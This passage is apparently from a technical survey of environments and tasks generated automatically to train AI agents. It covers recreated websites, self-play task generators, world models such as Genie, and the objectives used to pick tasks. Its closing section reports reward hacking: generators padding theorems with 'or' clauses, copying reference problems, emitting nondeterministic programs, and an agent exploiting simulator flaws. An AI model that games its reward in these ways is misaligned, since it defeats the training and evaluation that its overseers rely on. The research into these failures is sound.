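Mock services and invented apps may not look much like the software people use. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) instead recreate existing websites in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*. Training agents on the original sites would carry the usual risks of acting on real systems, and many sites block automated visitors.

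The researchers gave screenshots of each site to GPT-5.2, working as a coding agent. It wrote a functioning copy with its own database, plus a software library that gives programs direct access to the data. It then tested the copy in a browser and fixed the faults it found. On average, making a site and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60. The researchers made 149 sites with about 50 tasks each, or 7,400 tasks in all.

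Each task comes with a validation program that computes the expected answer. For example, one task on a copy of an apartment-rental site is to find the name and price of the cheapest listing in Columbus, Ohio. The program searches for listings in Columbus, sorts them by price and returns the first. If the site had no listings there, the program would fail and reveal the problem.

The validation program gets its answer through the software library, but the agent has to use the web pages, so a task can pass validation and still be impossible in the browser. When four graduate students tested a sample of the sites, search worked 81% of the time and filters 88%. They judged that 90% of the sampled tasks were possible but only 76% of the checkers were correct. Chae and colleagues found that checkers were most often wrong because a reset had filled the database with new random data, which left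 the checker with an out-of-date answer. Running the validation program again fixes this. The sample seems to have contained only about 30 tasks, so these percentages are rough.

### One agent writes tasks and another tries them

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026) describes a system with two agents. GLM-5.1 invents a domain, such as a day spa, and writes its database and tools. It also writes a customer's request, a success checker V and a reference solution, which is a list of tool calls. A program then replays those calls and requires

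V(s₀) = 0 and V(s*) = 1,

where s₀ is the starting state and s* is the state after the reference solution. The first condition rules out tasks that are already complete, and the second rules out tasks whose own solution fails. Unlike a validation program with direct access to the data, the replay uses the same tools as the agent.

The second agent, GPT-5-mini, attempts each task 20 times. The first task in a domain must be easy enough for GPT-5-mini to solve at least 80% of the time. GLM-5.1 then writes up to four harder versions, adding records, budget limits, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes in the request. Each version has a lower target success rate than the one before, down to 0–20%. Prime Intellect took this gradual approach from DeepSeek-V3.2 and found it much easier than asking for a hard task straight away. More than 1,000 copies of GLM-5.1 worked in parallel for several days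 and produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains.

On the hardest versions of the tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 25% of the time and GLM-5.1 79%. The second result is good evidence that an agent can complete most of these versions from the request alone, although GLM-5.1 also wrote the tasks and may make the same assumptions that the tasks rely on.

The success rate doesn't show why an agent fails. Prime Intellect describes one spa task as having a $195 budget and a rule against using the same therapist twice. The customer's request, as quoted, gives a budget of $200 and doesn't mention the rule. If the checker enforces the lower figure, an agent that spends $198 will satisfy the customer and fail the task. A reference solution costing $190 would pass under either budget, so the replay test can't detect the discrepancy. The filter may select for such errors in the harder versions, because unfair failures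 lower the success rate just as difficult reasoning does.

### Starting from the solution

In *AutoGym*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes a blueprint that specifies which records matter, how they lead to the answer, what misleading data to include and how to check the result. The system then builds the environment and applies the solution steps to the finished data to calculate the expected answer.

In one example, the agent has to find out whether a manufacturer's metal suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region deliver on time. Of the 96 relevant deliveries in the database, 78 (81.25%) were on time. A separate policy table sets the target at 90%. It also lists a target of 85% for a different measure, to catch agents that don't read carefully. The request contains none of these numbers, only the question of whether "our APAC vendors" are "hitting the mark this quarter". A setting from 0 to 1 controls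 how much the request leaves out, and a reconciliation check confirms that the agent can find every omitted value in the environment.

The order of work doesn't remove the need for repairs. Three rounds of repair reduced the 350 candidate tasks in the harder of two configurations to 280. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.3 on 57% of the original candidates but on only 39% of the repaired set, because defects had caused much of the apparent difficulty.

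The published examples also contain other kinds of errors. The supplier request never mentions metals. Under the blueprint, the agent must infer from who is asking that the request is about metals, but agents in the experiments received only the request and the tools. An agent could reasonably have checked all the Asia-Pacific suppliers, and would then probably have got a different answer.

Another task is to find which schools fall short of an 85% target for completing student evaluations on time. The database lists one school as having completed 20 of 24, which is 83.3%, but gives the percentage as 84.6%. The expected answer repeats this mistake, giving a shortfall of 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.7. The checker accepts only answers within half a point of the expected one, so it would reject an agent that did the arithmetic correctly. Calculating the expected answer from the environment's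 data ensures that the answer matches the data, even when the data are wrong.

### Task first or solution first

An invented office task makes the two orders easier to compare. Suppose an agent in a company's expenses system is asked to approve Dana's March travel claims that are within the company limit and report the total. Dana's claims are for $40, $85 and $120, and the limit is $100 per claim. The agent should approve the first two and report $125.

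A task-first generator writes the request and then builds a system to support it. A solution-first generator starts with the data and the steps of the solution. If the data consists of claims and a limit, for example, the steps might be to look up the limit, select the claims, approve them and add them up. The generator runs those steps on the finished database and then writes a request to match.

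| Possible error | Task first | Solution first |
|---|---|---|
| The database has no March claims for Dana | Remains unless something attempts the task | Running the steps reveals it |
| The agent has no tool for approving claims | Remains unless something attempts the task | Running the steps reveals it only if they use the agent's tools |
| The checker expects a total that doesn't match the records | Remains if the model guesses the total | Calculating the total from the records prevents it |
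| The request leaves out "travel", but the checker counts only travel claims | Less likely, because the checker follows from the request | Remains, because the steps already select travel claims |
| The checker passes an agent that also approves the $120 claim | Remains | Remains |

The first three errors depend more on whether the system carries out a solution before accepting the task than on the order of writing. The recreated websites and Prime Intellect's system both include this check without a full blueprint. Agent World Model could add it by having a strong agent attempt every task, though this would also discard some tasks that are possible but very hard.

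One advantage of starting with the task is that the request can reflect what somebody would plausibly want before anyone considers how to check it. Generating the solution first can make the environment feel contrived. A language model rated the realism of the environments in AutoGym's harder collection at 86 out of 100, taking off points mainly because the misleading data didn't fit in naturally.

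Neither order reveals the last error in the table, nor would the reference solutions in *Envs-FORGE*. To find it, somebody has to give the checker a wrong solution, such as a database in which all three claims are approved, and see whether it passes.

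## Environments simulated by neural networks instead of code

The systems described so far write environments as code. Learned simulators, such as the world models introduced earlier, instead use a neural network to predict what the agent will observe next, which may be a picture or the text that a tool or website would return.

In the notation of the earlier tuple, a program draws the next state from P(s′ | s, a) and derives the observation from that state. A learned simulator keeps no separate state. It draws each observation directly from

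p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ),

a distribution fitted to recordings. If the agent has left a door open behind it, the network can only work that out from the past observations and actions it still has access to.

### Genie: learning the controls from video

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained *Genie*, a simulator of this kind, on videos of two-dimensional platform games, in which a character runs and jumps across a landscape seen from the side. They filtered 55 million clips down to 6.8 million, totalling about 30,000 hours of play, at 160 by 90 pixels and ten frames a second. World models usually learn from recordings that include the player's actions. Internet videos don't show which buttons the player pressed, so Genie also has to infer the actions.

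The first of its three parts, the video tokenizer, compresses each frame by dividing it into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and replacing every patch with one of 1,024 codes. The rest of the system then handles roughly 900 codes per frame instead of 14,400 pixels. The codes also draw on earlier frames, so they can carry some information about motion. A decoder turns the codes back into a picture.

The latent action model infers what the player did. It consists of an encoder, which sees the next frame, and a decoder, which has to predict that frame without seeing it:

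aₜ = encoder(x₁, …, xₜ₊₁)

x̂ₜ₊₁ = decoder(x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ)

Here xₜ is a frame, x̂ₜ₊₁ is the predicted next frame and aₜ is the inferred action. The encoder can pass on only one of eight values per frame, or three bits, which is far too little to describe a picture. It therefore has to convey whatever matters most and can't be predicted from earlier frames, such as whether a character standing at the edge of a gap is about to jump.

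This procedure doesn't guarantee that a value corresponds to a button, since an enemy's movement is also hard to guess. But Bruce and colleagues found that each value kept the same meaning across different starting pictures. After training, they kept only the eight values from this part, and the player picks one at each step. They compare learning what each value does to learning the buttons on a new controller. When they inferred the actions from the tokenizer's codes instead of the original pixels, the actions had less influence on the generated video, possibly because compression had removed some of the movement.

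The dynamics model, by far the largest part with 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the next frame's codes from past codes and actions. It learns by filling in codes hidden during training. To start a game, the user supplies a picture, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, and chooses an action. The model fills in the next frame's codes over 25 passes, and the decoder turns them into an image. The new frame then becomes part of the history for the next prediction.

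Genie generated each frame from at most the previous 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play, so anything off screen for longer could come back changed. It produced about one frame per second, a tenth of the frame rate of its training videos.

Bruce and colleagues tested the inferred actions on CoinRun, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never seen. The latent action model labelled videos of an expert player with inferred actions, and a policy learned to predict those labels. The policy did as well as one trained entirely on the expert's real actions, and needed as few as 200 examples of those actions to translate the labels into the game's controls. The inferred actions are therefore meaningful, but the policy learned from recordings of CoinRun, not from practice in a world generated by Genie.

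### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds that a person or agent controls with a keyboard and mouse. The model starts from a single image and generates each compressed frame by gradually removing noise. Its worlds stay consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples last 10 to 20 seconds. The full model produced these examples, and a faster version ran in real time at lower quality.

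SIMA is a DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. The researchers placed it in a generated scene with a red door and a blue door, and it opened whichever one they told it to. They also used SIMA to test the simulator, for instance by sending it behind a house to see whether the surroundings stayed consistent. In one of the published failures, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

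Genie 3 generates worlds from a text description at 720p and 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, reported that these worlds remain largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. The agent SIMA pursued goals in them by sending movement commands. Genie 3 received the commands but not the goals, as a physics engine would. The user can also type in an event, such as a change in the weather or a new character. The agent can take only a limited range of actions, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list interactions between several agents, legible text and accurate real places as weaknesses. DeepMind has since worked on real places by adding locations from Street View. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Genie's researchers give robotics and disaster simulation as their main aims, ahead of games.

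SIMA 2, built on Google's Gemini models, can also act in Genie 3 worlds. According to the news summary *deepmind unveils sima 2 a gemini powered agent*, Gemini sets the agent tasks and gives it feedback so it can improve by trial and error. Some of this practice took place in newly generated Genie worlds, according to DeepMind's announcement, which probably makes SIMA 2 the clearest case of an agent trained in Genie worlds. The agent completes about 65% of its tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA. That gain can't be attributed to the generated worlds, because SIMA 2 also learned from people playing commercial games and uses Gemini to help it plan.

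DeepMind announced Genie 4, the latest Genie model, on October 27, 2026. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) describe real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. The model became available to eligible subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, which *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) describes as double Genie 3's limit. This seems to conflict with the "few minutes" reported for Genie 3, but the doubling is probably relative to Genie 3's trial version. *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网, makes that comparison. Google had opened a public prototype in January, as *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced.

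A language model now also helps run the simulation. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks a requested event into steps, monitors the frames as Genie 4 generates them and adjusts the plan if the user intervenes. If a stove catches fire, for example, smoke should appear, the sprinklers should start and people should react. A network that only predicts the next frame can easily fail to follow such a sequence.

Objects in simulated worlds still change when they shouldn't. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' informal observations of a few clips from the launch videos. In one, a castle tower turns from square to round, and in another, a motorcyclist gains a helmet although the prompt specified a rider without one. Google also acknowledges that objects and details can drift in longer sessions.

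### Language models that stand in for software

Agents that work through tools need only text from their environment, so a language model can write the replies that the tools would have returned. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a system that does this. In one of the paper's examples, an airline's agent looks up a customer. The simulating model's reference material contains no such lookup, so the model takes what it can from the customer's reservation and makes up an email address and a date of birth. This works as long as those details are still in the model's context when the agent asks for them again.

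To produce demonstrations, Simia gives GPT-5 or o4-mini the tool descriptions, the rules and one existing recording. The model then writes an entire new recording in a single pass, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tools' replies. Simple rules repair formatting errors and reject calls to tools that don't exist. Because no tool runs, a reply can be correctly formatted but still wrong. Li and colleagues turned about 5,000 customer-service recordings into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000 recordings.

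Simia can also support reinforcement learning, with o4-mini responding to each of the agent's actions. When the attempt ends, o4-mini reads the whole exchange and gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

Li and colleagues tested the trained agents on benchmarks that run as ordinary software. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, improved from an average of 36.9% to 58.9% on airline and retail customer-service tasks after training on simulated recordings. Training on simulated recordings worked about as well as training on the same number from real environments on two groups of benchmarks, and better on a third. But the two sets of recordings also differed in other ways. Some of the real ones came from an older model, GPT-4. For the office tasks, each real recording involved one application, while the simulated ones were designed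 to involve several, as the test tasks did.

The comparison for reinforcement learning is more direct, but it covers only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on one benchmark, OfficeBench:

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

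Judging by the percentages, each test probably had just over 50 tasks, so the simulated environment's lead amounts to two or three tasks in each column. Li and colleagues attribute this lead to more informative feedback from the simulator than from the real software. When an agent tried to book a meeting at a bad time, the real software returned a fixed error message, while the message from o4-mini explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break.

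Li and colleagues describe their method as working without access to a benchmark's underlying data, but their published prompt for simulating OfficeBench includes the task's data. The OfficeBench result therefore shows that a language model can stand in for the office software when given the files, but it is weaker evidence that the model can also invent them. In the customer-service experiments, where the simulator had only a reference conversation, reinforcement learning added about two to three percentage points, but they did not compare this with results from a real environment.

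DreamGym, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, uses a language model trained to simulate environments. The model reasons about the consequences of an action before it writes the next state and the reward. It draws on a store of past experience to keep its answers realistic. The store starts with recordings from the real environment and grows during training. DreamGym also writes new tasks to challenge the current agent, while GenEnv goes further and trains the simulator alongside the agent. Chen and colleagues reported that agents trained entirely in simulation matched agents trained with standard algorithms in the real environments. Starting in simulation and finishing in the real environment produced further gains with far fewer real interactions. This may be the more practical use, because training in the real environment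 can still reveal errors in the simulator.

### Programs that reproduce an existing environment

A code world model lies between the two approaches. It is a program that a language model writes to imitate an existing environment. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a description of an environment and recorded steps from it, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. A candidate program's score depends on how often it correctly predicts the next state and reward from the state and action. The language model then improves the program, fixes its errors or writes a new one, and a tree search concentrates on the most promising candidates.

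Like Genie, such a program depends on recordings, but it runs fast and a person can read it. It also needs the states in a form that code can handle, such as the positions of pieces on a board, which raw video doesn't provide. Its errors are likely to be in rules that rarely come up in the recordings. For example, if players of a card game must reshuffle the deck when it runs out, but no recorded game lasts that long, a program without the reshuffle can still get a perfect score. An exact copy is hard to achieve even for short stretches of play, as the earlier comparison of game programs showed.

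### Code and learned simulation compared

| | Newly written program | Code world model | Video world model | Language model as simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Follows its own rules indefinitely, including any mistaken ones | The same, but the rules may differ from the original's | Drifts within minutes | Depends on what remains in the prompt |
| Cost per step | Usually very low | Usually very low | A large network runs for every frame | A large model runs for every action |
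| Range of worlds | Whatever the code and its simulator can express | Existing environments with states that code can represent | Scenes related to the training videos | Whatever text can describe |
| Inspectable state | Yes | Yes | No, only the frames | Only the written exchange, plus any data in the prompt |
| Usual source of reward | Code that reads the state | Code that imitates the original reward | A model that judges the frames | A model that judges the exchange |

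The short lifespan of video worlds follows from the way they are generated. Each frame builds on earlier predictions, so errors accumulate. Suppose, as a simplification, that every frame has the same small, independent chance ε of introducing a lasting error. The chance of getting through n frames without one is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Two minutes at 24 frames per second is 2,880 frames. For even a 50% chance of an error-free run, the probability of an error in each frame, ε, could be at most about 1 in 4,150. By contrast, the bridge environment from *OMNI-EPIC* computes the position of every segment from the elapsed time, so the positions would still be correct after a week.

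For software agents, the cost of a coded environment comes mostly from building it, while the cost of a simulated one comes mostly from using it. Agent World Model generates an application once, and each tool call afterwards is a cheap database operation. Simia needs no application, but every action requires a call to o4-mini with up to 60,000 tokens of context. With 16 attempts at a task and up to 25 actions in each, a single task can take 400 calls, plus 16 more to judge the attempts. Such a simulator makes most sense for environments that an agent will visit only briefly, or that would be very hard to program.

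The reward is probably the greater difficulty. A video world has no state to look up, so another model has to judge the attempt from the frames, as Gemini does for SIMA 2. If the task is to fetch a key and unlock a door, and the key disappears while the agent is looking elsewhere, the judge will count the attempt as a failure even though the task had become impossible. In a text simulation, the same model may write the tool's reply and later judge the outcome, so if it wrongly reports that a file was saved, it may then reward the agent for saving it. The cube-pushing checker in *OMNI-EPIC* was also wrong, but anyone could find the mistake by reading a few lines of code.

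### What a convincing demonstration leaves open

TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* quotes Google as saying that practice in more realistic worlds brings agents closer to "successful deployment in the physical world". The launch videos don't establish whether it does. Popular AI points out that Google shortened the sequences and published no repeatable physics test. A watermelon that bursts believably in one clip may burst differently under the same blow in the next, and an agent learning how hard to hit things would need consistent results. Popular AI suggests tests that others could repeat, such as placing an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back to check on it, then doing this many times and counting the failures.

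Even a simulator that passed such tests might be a poor place to train, because reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that earns reward only when the simulation is wrong. A person exploring a generated castle has no reason to look for such flaws. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent inside a neural network's imitation of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. The agent survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the imitation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than moving at random, because it had learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. Making the simulation more random, and so harder to exploit, lowered the average to 918 steps in the imitation but raised it to 1,092 in the real game.

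## How a generator can satisfy its own objective without making useful tasks

A task generator needs a rule for choosing which task to make next. Depending on the system, the rule may be a prompt instruction to make something new, a score that decides which tasks the agent practises, or a reward used to train the generator. None of these directly measures how useful a task is, because that would require training an agent on the task and then testing it on other tasks, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. The usual objectives are easier to evaluate, but each gives high scores to some tasks that teach the agent nothing.

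### What the common objectives measure

Novelty is how much a task differs from earlier ones. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Build the Environment*, calculate it as

N(e) = 1 − sim(e),

where e is a new environment. To get sim(e), they use embeddings to find the most similar earlier prompt and the most similar earlier code, and average the two similarities. An old problem in new wording can score well, and so can a new problem that nobody has any reason to solve.

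Learnability depends on p, the agent's success rate on the task:

p(1 − p).

This objective is the variance of a result that is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It is zero for tasks that the agent always or never completes, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. It does not depend on why attempts fail.

Learning progress is the recent change in the success rate. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, define it as

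LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|,

where p_recent is a moving average of the success rate, p_gradual is a smoother, slower version of that average, and f magnifies changes at low success rates. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a task that the agent is forgetting also scores highly and returns to the curriculum. So does any task at which the agent is improving, however trivial.

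Regret is the gap between the best possible return in an environment and the agent's own. If J_θ(π) is the expected return of policy π in an environment with settings θ, then

regret(π, θ) = max_π′ J_θ(π′) − J_θ(π).

Nobody knows the best possible return in a newly made environment, so systems must estimate it. PAIRED, by Dennis and colleagues, gets the estimate from a second agent. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general version, which subtracts the agent's average return from the highest return seen so far. A lucky high return can make this kind of estimate overstate how much the agent can improve.

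Interestingness has no formula, so a language model judges it from a description of the task and a list of what the agent can already do. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies the task's chance of selection by 0.001.

### The argument for asking a language model

Faldor and colleagues take their case for relying on a language model's sense of what is interesting from *OMNI*. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues argued that an agent guided only by learning progress could spend its whole training rearranging silverware. Formulas for novelty don't solve this because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But people often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and Zhang and colleagues hoped a language model could do the same.

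The OMNI paper tested whether a language model could filter out boring tasks in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. To 15 tasks considered interesting, it added 90 boring ones, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. Agents learned more when GPT-3 filtered out the boring tasks than when the system chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. But the boring tasks were numerical repeats, which a language model can easily spot, so the test doesn't show that the model's judgement holds up when nobody has labelled the boring tasks in advance. Goodhart's law also applies, because a model's verdict becomes a less reliable measure of a task's interest once a system selects or trains a generator to obtain that verdict.

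### A sound task and a coin toss

Suppose an agent passes each of two tasks half the time. The first task is sound. The agent has to find the cheapest flight, and it often forgets to add the baggage fee. In the second, the checker ignores the agent's work and passes attempts at random. A programmer can come close to writing such a checker by accident, for example by requiring a list in an order that changes from run to run.

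Now suppose that practice raises the success rate on the first task to 0.8. Practice can't change the second. Leaving out the reweighting function f, the scores are:

| Score | Sound task | Coin-toss checker |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability before practice | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regret estimated from the best attempt so far | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True regret before practice | 0.5 | 0 |
| Learning progress after practice | 0.3 | 0 |

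True regret is zero for the coin toss because even a perfect agent passes only half the time. Estimated regret stays above zero, however, because one lucky pass sets the best known return at 1. Measuring learning progress distinguishes the tasks without requiring the best return to be known.

Measuring progress requires enough attempts. If a system measures the success rate on the coin toss with eight attempts before practice and eight after, the difference between the two measurements has a standard deviation of 0.25, almost as large as the real progress on the sound task. With 200 attempts each time, the standard deviation falls to 0.05. OMNI's moving averages help, and so does its adjustment of the agent's success rate for the rate that random actions achieve, since random actions would also pass the coin toss half the time. Neither feature helps when the agent gradually learns to fool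 a checker, because the agent's success rate really does rise.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

A generator that maximises regret can keep producing tasks the agent can't improve at, even if it measures regret exactly. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. For each position of the prize, the best policy opens the right door and gets a return of 1. An agent that can't see the prize can guarantee an expected return of at most 0.5, by choosing at random, so a regret of 0.5 remains however long it trains. If the generator can also make mazes, but the agent's regret in every maze is below 0.5, the generator will keep producing door tasks and the agent will never improve at mazes.

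*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem in the theory behind PAIRED. The goal in that theory is a policy whose largest regret in any environment is as small as possible. An agent can reach this goal and still have plenty to learn in environments where its regret isn't the largest. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on the highest-regret levels stopped improving too early. The paper's algorithm, ReMiDi, also requires sensible behaviour in the remaining levels, and agents trained with it kept learning. Estimating regret remains a practical problem, and *No Regrets* (2024) examines the approximations in use and how to improve them.

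### Generators trained on the solver's success rate

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models to generate tasks for a solver, which may be a second model or the same one. Most of these systems reward the generator for tasks of the right difficulty.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one model as both generator and solver. It writes small Python programs and sets tasks such as predicting a program's output or finding an input that produces a given output. Running the program supplies the correct answer. If the solver succeeds on some attempts but not all, the generator's reward is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. Otherwise, the generator receives a penalty. Unlike learnability, this reward is highest for tasks the solver almost never completes, including those it passes only by luck.

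*CompassPlay* (2026) measured what this reward adds by also training the solver without rewarding the generator. Average accuracy on coding tests rose from 46.6% to 55.0% without the reward and to 56.9% with it. On mathematics tests, it rose from 40.5% to 48.0% without the reward and to 47.7% with it. Most of the improvement evidently came from training the solver, though small differences between the two versions mean little because the one without the reward ran only once.

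*R-Zero* (2025) generates mathematics questions in words, so it cannot check answers by running a program. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the training label. The generator gets a higher reward when the answers disagree. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 if some but not all of the answers match, and 0 otherwise. Both rules can reward a vague question as if it were a good challenge, because the solver may read it in several ways and give different answers.

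R-Zero raised the average score of one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks after three rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of correct labels, judged against a strong model such as GPT-4, fell from 79% to 63%, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves*. When Shi and colleagues ran R-Zero on three models with more prior training, the average score of each fell by between 0.6 and 2.0 points. The method may work mainly for models with a lot of easy improvement left.

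Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, apply a similar idea to agents that use tools. They train a simulator to write tasks, with the reward

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate and β sets how sharply the reward falls away from one half. They support this choice with a proof. In a standard learning rule, each attempt changes the policy by

g = (r − p)∇log π(a),

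where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and ∇log π(a) is the change in the network's weights that makes the attempted actions a more likely. Guo and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how much that last term varies, that the average of ‖g‖², the squared size of the change, is proportional to p(1 − p) up to constant factors. It is therefore largest at medium difficulty.

The proof concerns only the size of the weight changes, not their direction. With the coin-toss checker, r is independent of the agent's actions, so the average of g is exactly zero while the average of ‖g‖² is as large as for a sound task. The agent's weights therefore move a lot, but in random directions. A second theorem shows that, given enough attempts, the generator's reward correctly ranks tasks by how close their success rates are to one half, so a task graded by a coin toss would rank first.

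The success rate on GenEnv's tasks rose from 14% and stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of the training. Tasks decided by a coin toss would also have a success rate in that range, so the rate alone doesn't show that the tasks were useful. Better evidence that many of them were useful is that the agent's average over five outside benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 53.6%. On a validation set, GenEnv also did 12.3% better than a version that wrote new tasks without training the simulator.

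### Environments that a model writes for itself

Shi and colleagues try to avoid unreliable labels by having a model write reusable environments instead of single questions. In their system, EvoEnv, one model both writes Python programs and solves the problems they produce. Each program draws random instances of a problem, computes the answers, words the problem for the solver and scores the solver's response. They argue that a model can often write a correct procedure that it can't reliably carry out in words. For instance, it can write a line of code that sorts a list but still make mistakes when it sorts a long list itself. Once the system accepts a program, the scoring code no longer changes, so the solver can't shift the labels as it learns.

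The generator's reward favours a success rate of 0.3 and adds a bonus for novelty. One run started from ten human-written examples and produced 840 accepted environments in 100 training steps. The solver's average score on its training problems fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the problems became harder, while its accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. The average score on standard benchmarks rose by 2.2 to 3.9 points for the same three models whose average R-Zero had lowered.

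The novelty bonus seems to have helped, since removing it cut one model's average gain from 2.4 points to 0.6. Even with the bonus, 68.2% of the generated environments involved number theory. Names such as "PrimeGCDChain" and "SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain" suggest that some of the novelty came from recombining the same mathematical concepts.

### Gaming that researchers have observed

A generator can exploit a difficulty reward even when the checker makes no mistakes. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a generator and a solver on theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The generator was given a theorem that the solver had not yet proved and wrote a simpler, related one. When its reward depended only on the solver's success rate, it increasingly wrote theorems whose conclusions were long lists of clauses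 joined by "or". The share of such conclusions rose above 80%, compared with under 10% in the original theorems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times longer. To prove "A or B or C", the solver only has to prove one part, so adding clauses is probably an easy way to adjust the difficulty. The solver got more problems to train on but proved fewer of the target theorems than with a generator that avoided this pattern.

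In GenEnv, the agent's responses grew from 137 to 204 tokens. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of more complex reasoning, but responses can also grow longer because tasks become needlessly convoluted.

*CompassPlay* reports a different shortcut, in which the generator copies a problem it is shown. The method rewards a generator when training on its task would change the solver in roughly the same direction as training on a reference problem. A copy satisfies this objective almost perfectly, because it changes the solver in almost the same way as the original. In the Lean experiment, the reference was a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the generator could see it. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies of the theorem shown. In one audited iteration, 77.5% differed only in the names of theorems or variables, or in spacing.

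In one experiment, a generator produced tasks close to the coin toss. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict their output. Their system normally accepted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. Without this filter, the generator produced programs whose output depended on Python's random ordering of some collections, on how it displays decimals, or on side effects. The solver's accuracy fell from about 14% before training to below 1%, even though its reward was based on the programs' real outputs. With the filter, accuracy rose to about 70%.

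To find the cause, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language where every valid program has exactly one output. Solvers rewarded for correct answers no longer collapsed when the filter was off, which suggests that unpredictable outputs caused their collapse in Python. Solvers rewarded for agreement among their own answers still collapsed. Such a solver can earn full reward by always giving the same wrong answer, and in the Python experiment this happened within about 200 steps.

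### Failures that remain predictions

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) warns that a generator with enough freedom to set problems can reach its best possible reward at the solver's expense. It might also settle on one kind of task where the solver can't keep improving, so learning stops while the generator's reward stays high. A checker that passed attempts at random, at exactly the rate the generator's reward favours, would have this effect. The paper suggests stopping the generator's training before it finds such a strategy. The randomness Pu and colleagues observed was accidental, rather than something a generator had learned to add for reward.

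Under EvoEnv's formula, the generator could also score quite well by writing strange, broken programs that never enter training. Any program that runs can receive a novelty bonus of at least 2 × N(e). The penalty for inconsistent results is only 0.25, so an inconsistent program with a novelty of 0.5 still scores at least 0.75. A valid program can receive at most 1 for its difficulty. The generator didn't do this in the published run, where the share of programs that passed the first four automatic checks rose from 42% to 63%, but that run was short.

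A third prediction concerns how researchers measure progress. ANNECS, an earlier measure, counts the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when the system created them and that its agents eventually solved. Faldor and colleagues' version, ANNECS-OMNI, also requires a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model such as GPT-4o) to judge the task interesting compared with those already solved. Over five runs, OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than versions without its archive or without its judgements of interestingness. The count kept rising for as long as Faldor and colleagues could afford to run the system.

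However, the full system also uses a foundation model's judgement to choose its tasks. Suppose it proposes 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are new and 900 are disguised repeats, and the judge accepts every new task and 5% of the repeats. The archive then receives 145 tasks, 45 of them repeats. If agents solve every task and the judge behind the measure makes the same mistakes, ANNECS-OMNI will be 145. This overstates progress by 45%, and running the system for longer won't reveal the error. If the second judge's mistakes were independent of the first's, it would reject nearly all the repeats, and ANNECS-OMNI would be about 102.

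Nobody has shown that OMNI-EPIC's generator met its own objective without making useful tasks. The user study compared people's judgments of success with the success checkers' results, but didn't test whether people found the tasks new or interesting. The checkers can also be wrong, and a false pass counts as a solved environment.

### Filters, judges and outside problems

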